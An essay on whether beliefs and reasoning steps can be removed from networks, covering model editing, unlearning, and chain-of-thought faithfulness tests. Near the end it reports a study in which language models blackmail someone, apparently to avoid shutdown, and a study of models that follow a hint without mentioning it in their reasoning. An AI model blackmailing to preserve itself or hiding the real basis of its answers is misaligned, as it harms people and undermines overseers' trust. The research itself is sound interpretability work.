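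They illustrate the first step with Inspector Clouseau, who has heard the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, so deleting one would not change his conclusion. Yet we assume that there is a fact about which belief he actually used. Ordinary talk about beliefs is therefore about which beliefs contributed to a conclusion, as well as which were necessary for it.

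Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to classify 16 sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 1 output, with 73 adjustable numbers in total. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the second stored the extra sentence.

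The fourth step needs a further assumption, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist. Astronomers rejected Ptolemy's account of the planets without concluding that there were no planets, whereas chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be more like phlogiston, because the networks contain nothing similar enough to identify with them, though they admit that such decisions are judgement calls.

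The third step is the weakest. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) objects that a representation can have effects even if it is spread across a network and shares all its parts with other representations. She also cites Forster and Saidel's simple distributed network, in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

A system with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose it stores one number as the sum of the weights and another as their difference. With weights of 4 and 2, the stored numbers are 6 and 2. Both numbers depend on both weights, so setting the first weight to zero changes both. But changing the weights to 1 and −1 reduces the sum to 0 and leaves the difference at 2, which deletes the first number without changing the second.

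Ramsey and colleagues anticipated something like this. They compare it to a computer that scatters the parts of a sentence across its memory but can still erase that sentence without erasing others. They concede that finding such a hidden code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics have to show that such a code is likely.

Other critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activation that a sentence produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last much longer than activations. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you rarely think about it. A network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they see no way to say that one disposition helped to produce an answer while another did not. This reply is stronger, because even if we can delete a belief, we still don't know whether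 Clouseau used it on a particular occasion.

Egan also finds the first step slightly too strong. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he must also forget that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. So even on the ordinary view, beliefs disappear in small groups, and an experiment that successfully deletes one belief should remove some others too.

### Editing one fact in a language model

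Large language models are distributed networks too, so researchers can test whether the facts in them are separable. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a method called ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one feed-forward block. The change can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even in sentences worded differently from the one used for the edit, while mostly preserving what it says about other landmarks. This is evidence that one fact stored in a distributed network can be changed without changing the rest.

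It is less clear that the edit changes a belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) says that something with beliefs should show some logical consistency, and examines whether changing one belief also changes those that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones alone. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what a model says about the Space Needle does not change what it names as Seattle's landmark, which needs a second edit. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether several editing methods also changed the facts that follow from an edit. A model edited to say that someone has a new son, for example, should also name that son's siblings correctly. The methods often failed to make such changes consistently.

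These failures aren't conclusive, because people also miss the consequences of what they believe. Ramsey and colleagues point out that someone can believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still look for them in the bedroom. But a person who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally name it when asked for a tower in Rome. If a model can't do this after an edit, the edit has changed its response to certain words about the tower more than its representation of Paris and Rome.

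A successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that a standard method for locating a fact barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. An edit can override information from elsewhere in the model without changing it.

Editing also differs from deletion, because it replaces the old fact with a new one. A belief has no obvious equivalent of zero. If a model no longer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, it might output "I don't know" when asked where the tower is, or it might output another French city. The right answer depends on which other beliefs should remain, which is why *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats editing as a problem of rational belief revision. Salehjahromi and colleagues conclude that nobody has deleted one memory without changing related knowledge. This may be partly because the methods are limited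 and partly because deleting a memory should change some related knowledge.

### The chess program and its queen

Some of what a system seems to believe or want may not be stored anywhere, even in a distributed form. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a chess programmer who complained that a rival program wanted to get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "get the queen out early".

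A simple program could behave this way if it gave higher scores to positions in which its pieces could reach more squares. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares and a knight only 8, so moving the queen out would often improve the score. A researcher looking for the queen rule would find no such rule to delete. Removing the count of reachable squares would probably keep the queen on its starting square, but it would also change how the program used every other piece. Calling that count "the queen rule" would repeat the mistake of calling a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor".

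This is the tacit representation that Harding's test for language models cannot detect. Dennett argues that every system must have some of it. If a program needed an explicit rule for everything it did, it would need another rule for applying that rule, and so on without end. At some point, the program has to be built to act correctly without an explicit rule.

A better test of the queen's behaviour is to change the position on the board and leave the program intact. If the program is maximising reachable squares, it should keep the queen on its starting square whenever moving another piece would open up more of them. A program with an explicit rule about the queen would move it anyway.

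### Would the knowledge grow back?

Early AI programs often stored knowledge as labelled symbols, for example by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested replacing such labels with meaningless ones, such as G1073, and seeing whether the program still looked impressive. If the programmer changes a label everywhere it occurs, the program runs exactly as before, because only the human reader uses the word's English meaning.

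Yudkowsky (2007), in *Truly Part Of You*, applies a related test to people. He recommends asking of anything you think you know, "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" Someone who has only heard a physicist say that light is waves could not recover the idea without asking a physicist again. The test gets harder as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he forgot all its proofs, but he is less sure that he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he forgot the theorem as well.

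A removal test asks whether a system fails without a part. Yudkowsky asks whether the rest of the system could rebuild the part. The answers can differ:

| | The person could rebuild it | The person could not rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing it causes failure | The quadratic formula, in an exam with no time to derive it | The Spanish word for "desk", when ordering one in Spanish |
| Losing it causes no failure | 9 × 8 = 72, for someone with time to subtract 8 from 80 | "Light is waves", for someone who only repeats the phrase |

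So whether a system needs a piece of knowledge doesn't determine whether it could rebuild that knowledge. Ramsey and colleagues' first network passed a small version of Yudkowsky's test. It was not trained on "Cats have legs", but it classified the sentence as true, presumably because it had learned that cats resemble dogs in other ways.

Yudkowsky treats being able to regenerate an idea as a sign of understanding it, but failing to regenerate one can be a sign of efficient storage. A reader who commented on his essay memorises as little as possible and derives the rest, so losing a few pieces at random would soon make the knowledge unrecoverable. Another reader compares this to a symmetric table. For example, a table of distances between 10 cities has 90 entries, but 45 are enough because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. Someone who memorises all 90 and notices the symmetry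 can recover a lost entry from the matching one, but someone who uses the symmetry to memorise only 45 can't, despite understanding the table equally well.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone has rebuilt an idea or remembered it. A third reader describes working out how to solve a quadratic equation long after leaving school and arriving at the standard formula. He couldn't tell how much faint memories had guided him.

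Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found a way round this problem for language models in 2024. They took models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to delete certain facts, and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on other facts targeted for deletion, which nobody could have guessed from the ones used in retraining. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

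## Removing steps from written reasoning

Most current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing down an intermediate result can help, because the result becomes part of the input for every later token. The text is therefore part of how the model computes its answer, and researchers can see its separate steps, which they can't do with a belief. A researcher can remove a step by deleting a sentence, then giving the model the question and the edited text and asking for the answer.

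Here is a problem from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make? A model might write "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and then "9 × 2 = 18". Someone who says that the model uses this reasoning could mean any of four things:

| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the text as a whole | Delete both steps | It no longer answers 18 |
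| The model needs one particular step | Delete only the subtraction | It no longer answers 18 |
| The meaning of a step matters | Change the 9 to an 8 and let the model continue | It answers 16 |
| The length of the text matters | Replace the text with a row of dots | It does better than with no text |

A model could need its written reasoning without needing any single step in it, like the lamp with two batteries. Deleting the subtraction leaves "9 × 2 = 18", which contains the answer, and deleting the multiplication leaves the model with only that calculation to do.

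### Early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran some of the first such tests, on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. As *LIFT* (2025) points out, this tests a step together with everything after it. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

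A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the text more than in any other set except algebra. This could happen if, for every hundred questions, the reasoning corrected ten wrong answers and made nine correct ones wrong.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and had the model rewrite everything after it. In one example, the correct answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67%. This tests whether a wrong step constrains what follows, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates from whether the model needs the step at all.

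Rewording the written reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and replacing it with dots was no better than leaving it out. So the meaning of the text mattered for this model on some tasks, and length alone did not help. Length could still help other models, since Jacob Pfau and colleagues have shown that filler tokens can serve as steps in a hidden computation.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning in most of these early tests, probably because they could answer more of the questions directly. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) uses a task on which direct answers are no better than chance, and on that task larger models rely more on written steps.

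Cutting the text short can also reduce accuracy more than removing all of it. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, limited DeepSeek-V3.2 to half its usual number of tokens on maths problems. It got 17% right, compared with 53% when it answered without written reasoning. They suggest that an unfinished argument misleads the model, though some runs may have ended before the model stated an answer. Either way, a low score after a cut does not show that the model needed the missing part.

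### One step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task. They split each reply into steps and ran three tests:

- Necessity: delete one step and check whether the answer changes.
- Sufficiency: keep one step, delete the others, and check whether the answer stays the same.
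- Shuffling: put the steps in a random order and check whether the answer changes.

When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, only 0.1% of its reasoning steps were necessary and 98.2% were sufficient. For the review "very, very slow", it wrote several reasons for calling the review negative. Its answer stayed the same when any one reason was removed, and when any one reason was kept without the others. But every test included the review, so the model could have based its answer on the review alone.

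A comparison with direct answers helps to detect this. Basu and Chakraborty asked each model for 100 answers per task without reasoning, and used the difference in accuracy to define three modes:

| Mode | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Steps individually necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | more than 20 points | more than 20% |
| Scaffolding | more than 20 points | 20% or less |
| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20% or less |

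Moonshot's model Kimi-K2.5 is an example of scaffolding. On the GSM8K maths problems, it got 95.6% right with reasoning, 94 points more than without. Yet only 1.4% of its reasoning steps were individually necessary, and shuffling the steps changed only 1.5% of answers. Applied one step at a time, the strong form of the removal criterion would imply that the model depends on almost none of the text, although the text seems to account for nearly all of its success.

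Redundancy could explain this, as in the problem about the ducks, but the sufficiency result suggests that something else was happening too. Kimi-K2.5 recovered its answer from 90.9% of single steps. Most single steps in a word problem don't contain the answer, so the model must have worked out the rest during the test. If it did so by writing new reasoning, it could also put back a step that had been deleted. But if it didn't need to write anything, it should have scored far better than about 2% when asked for a direct answer.

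The direct scores are also suspect. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the reviews, where guessing between two options would give about 50%. Most likely, the direct prompt often failed to produce an answer that the scoring program could read. The 94-point gain may therefore be much too large. It is possible for the written reasoning to be necessary while its individual steps are not, but this needs a better demonstration.

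Some of the 16 models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, also reason in text that users cannot see. Basu and Chakraborty cut sentences only from the visible reply and describe no special handling of these models. A harmless deletion therefore shows at most that such a model did not need that sentence of its visible explanation. The model could still have needed its hidden reasoning, which it could have produced again in every test.

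A high necessity score can also mislead. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted news stories into four topics, 75.8% of its steps counted as necessary and 24.7% as sufficient. Picking topics at random would give almost the same figures, because 75% of the picks would differ from the original answer and 25% would match it. Gemini's accuracy on this task was only 35.6%. Basu and Chakraborty had already found an error in the program that read the topics. Correcting it raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. A similar error might still affect the Gemini figures.

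The evidence of dependence is more convincing for the smaller models. Across six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, an average of 55% of the steps in the maths problems were necessary. Without the subtraction step in the duck problem, Qwen3-0.6B answered $32, which is what Janet would make if she sold all 16 eggs. This error is better evidence than a changed answer alone, because it is what leaving out the subtraction would produce.

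An argument can also need a step that the model can do without. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes steps that are necessary because of their meaning or place in the argument from steps that affect the model's behaviour. For example, a teacher would mark down a solution that left out a subtraction step, even if every large model could finish the solution without that step.

### The answer line

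Written solutions often end with a line such as "The answer is 18". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this line can determine the result of a corruption test, in which researchers put errors into steps instead of deleting the steps.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, correct solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted one third of each solution at a time, for example by adding one to the numbers. Errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points, while errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. The last third included the answer line, so the model could copy a corrupted answer, such as "The answer is 19" instead of "The answer is 18". When Garcia removed only the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points. The 76-point drop therefore isn't good evidence that the important calculation comes late.

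He then combined correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect answer lines. These are the same model's accuracies:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

When the answer line is correct, wrong reasoning lowers the score by only 5 points, so a researcher who corrupted only the reasoning would conclude that it hardly matters. But correct reasoning raises the score by 38 points when the answer line is wrong. The model can use the steps, but it often copies the answer if one is given. How often it does so also depends on where the answer appears. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a heading before the question.

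The steps may still have helped when a model first wrote them. Garcia let the 3-billion-parameter model write its own solutions and stopped it after each step to ask for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after the first step and 56% of the time at the end. A model may therefore need its steps to produce an answer line, but not to read that line afterwards.

Garcia proposes three controls for corruption tests:

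1. Ask the question with no reasoning. If the model does as well as with the text, corrupting the text can't reveal how it uses it.
2. Record where the answer appears in the text.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

Garcia also recommends repeating the test with a neutral sentence in place of the answer line. If the sensitive part of the text moves, the first result reflected where the answer was, not where the calculation took place. But neutral sentences are as hard to find as neutral activations. After one that ended "Let me verify this computation", Phi-3-mini put a minus sign in front of 58 of 100 answers. A plainer sentence still lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.6% to 27.3% before he corrupted any of the text. He therefore looked separately at 76 problems that Qwen solved with both endings. On these, late errors lowered accuracy by 97.4 percentage points with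 the answer line and 10.5 without it.

The objection casts doubt on earlier claims about which part of a solution matters when the solutions ended with the answer. It applies to some of the 2023 results. The sample text that Lanham and colleagues print ends "The correct answer is choice (D)", so even the shortest cut would remove the answer. The objection applies less to their tests with inserted mistakes, because the model wrote the rest of the text again, including the answer line. If that line changed, the mistake had affected the reasoning that led to it.

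Basu and Chakraborty's low necessity scores have the opposite problem, since a stated answer could make every other step look unnecessary. They dropped sentences of fewer than 15 characters, which would remove a bare "Answer: B" but not a longer sentence that names the diagnosis. But copying the stated answer probably explains less of the effect in their largest models. When Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-32B correct reasoning with a wrong answer line, the model got 94% right and followed the wrong answer only 1% of the time.

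His results support the first of the four claims for small models. Qwen 2.5-3B got 6% right when given only the question and 96% when also given the steps, which had no answer line to copy.

### The smallest set of steps that keeps the answer

If several steps can replace one another, researchers have to delete them in combination. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, look for a minimal core, the smallest set of steps from which the model still gives its original answer. A text with 10 steps has 1,024 possible sets, so instead of testing them all, Chowdhury and Manocha try deleting each step, make the least harmful deletion that keeps the answer, and repeat until any further deletion would change the answer. This takes at most 55 trials for 10 steps.

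The shortcut can miss the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer. Suppose a text has steps A, B and C, and the model keeps its answer with A and B together or with C alone, but not with A alone or B alone. If the search deletes C first, it ends with A and B, because removing either one would now change the answer, even though C alone would have been enough. The method guarantees only that no single remaining step can be deleted without changing the answer.

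Across four models and six sets of questions, the average text shrank from 9.9 steps to 5.3, and the shortened texts kept the original answer 86% of the time. (If every deletion had to keep the answer, the figure should be 100%, so the models' answers may have varied between runs.) The choice of steps to remove also mattered. With 40% of steps removed, Chowdhury and Manocha's search kept the answer in 84% of cases, compared with 57% for random deletion.

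The removable share was 58% on easy problems and 34% on hard ones. It also depended on the unit, as it did for letters and words. It was 51% when the text was divided into sentences and 33% when it was divided into paragraphs.

A minimal core is enough for a reader who already has the question, but it may leave out steps the model needed to produce the answer. For the problem about the ducks, "9 × 2 = 18" could be a core by itself, although the model could not have written it without first working out the 9. This also explains why the cores work for other models. When a different model read them, they kept the answer 85% of the time, compared with 64% for random sets of the same size.

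### Writing the rest again

Deleting a sentence from a finished text leaves behind later sentences that the model wrote with the deleted one in view. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by discarding everything after a chosen point and letting the model write the rest again, 100 times. They compare the answers that follow a sentence $S$ with the answers that follow when the model writes a sentence $T$ of different meaning in its place:

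$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{KL}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T)\ \|\ p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers.

Bogdan and colleagues tried this on a model with 14 billion parameters and ten maths problems that it solved only some of the time. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The model's chance of reaching 19 rose sharply after its thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. When the researchers made the model answer immediately instead of continuing to reason, the thirteenth sentence no longer appeared important, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

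Across the problems, calculations appeared most important when the model had to answer immediately. Rewriting gave the most importance to plans and to sentences in which the model doubted or reconsidered its approach. The methods differ because an immediate answer depends on the results already in the text, while a rewritten continuation depends on the direction the model has taken.

A rewriting test can therefore miss a necessary step. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measure a model's chance of success from each point in a text, and give an example from a 1989 competition. The task is to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. It becomes easy for anyone who notices that

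$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)+1=(n^2+3n+1)^2$$

since with $n=28$ the answer is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time from the start, and 95% of the time once it has written this identity. Writing out the final sum leaves the chance at 95%, because the model would have done the sum anyway. The sum gets no credit, but the model may still need to do it. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about long multiplications.

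When the model rewrites the text, it may also restore what someone removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many interventions it took to keep an idea out of the text. They studied a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed. Sentences about planning the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects.

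The second result follows partly from the method. To measure a sentence's effect, Macar and colleagues keep only the continuations in which its content never reappears. A text that never mentions a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whether or not the planning sentence causes it. The first result is more informative, but it concerns the sentence about survival rather than the motive, because deleting the sentence doesn't change the prompt or any internal state that led the model to write it.

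Macar and colleagues also found that hand-written insertions usually changed the models' decisions much less than sentences the models wrote themselves at the same point. A model may ignore or soon override a sentence that does not fit its own text. So if editing a step has little effect, as in many corruption tests, that is poor evidence that steps of that kind do not matter.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out the reason for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four requirements for reasoning that faithfully explains an answer: the steps must make a difference, the conclusion must depend on them, and the account must be complete and sound. Removal tests mainly check the first two. Macar and colleagues studied incomplete accounts using multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong.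 They selected 40 texts in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in texts written with a hint.
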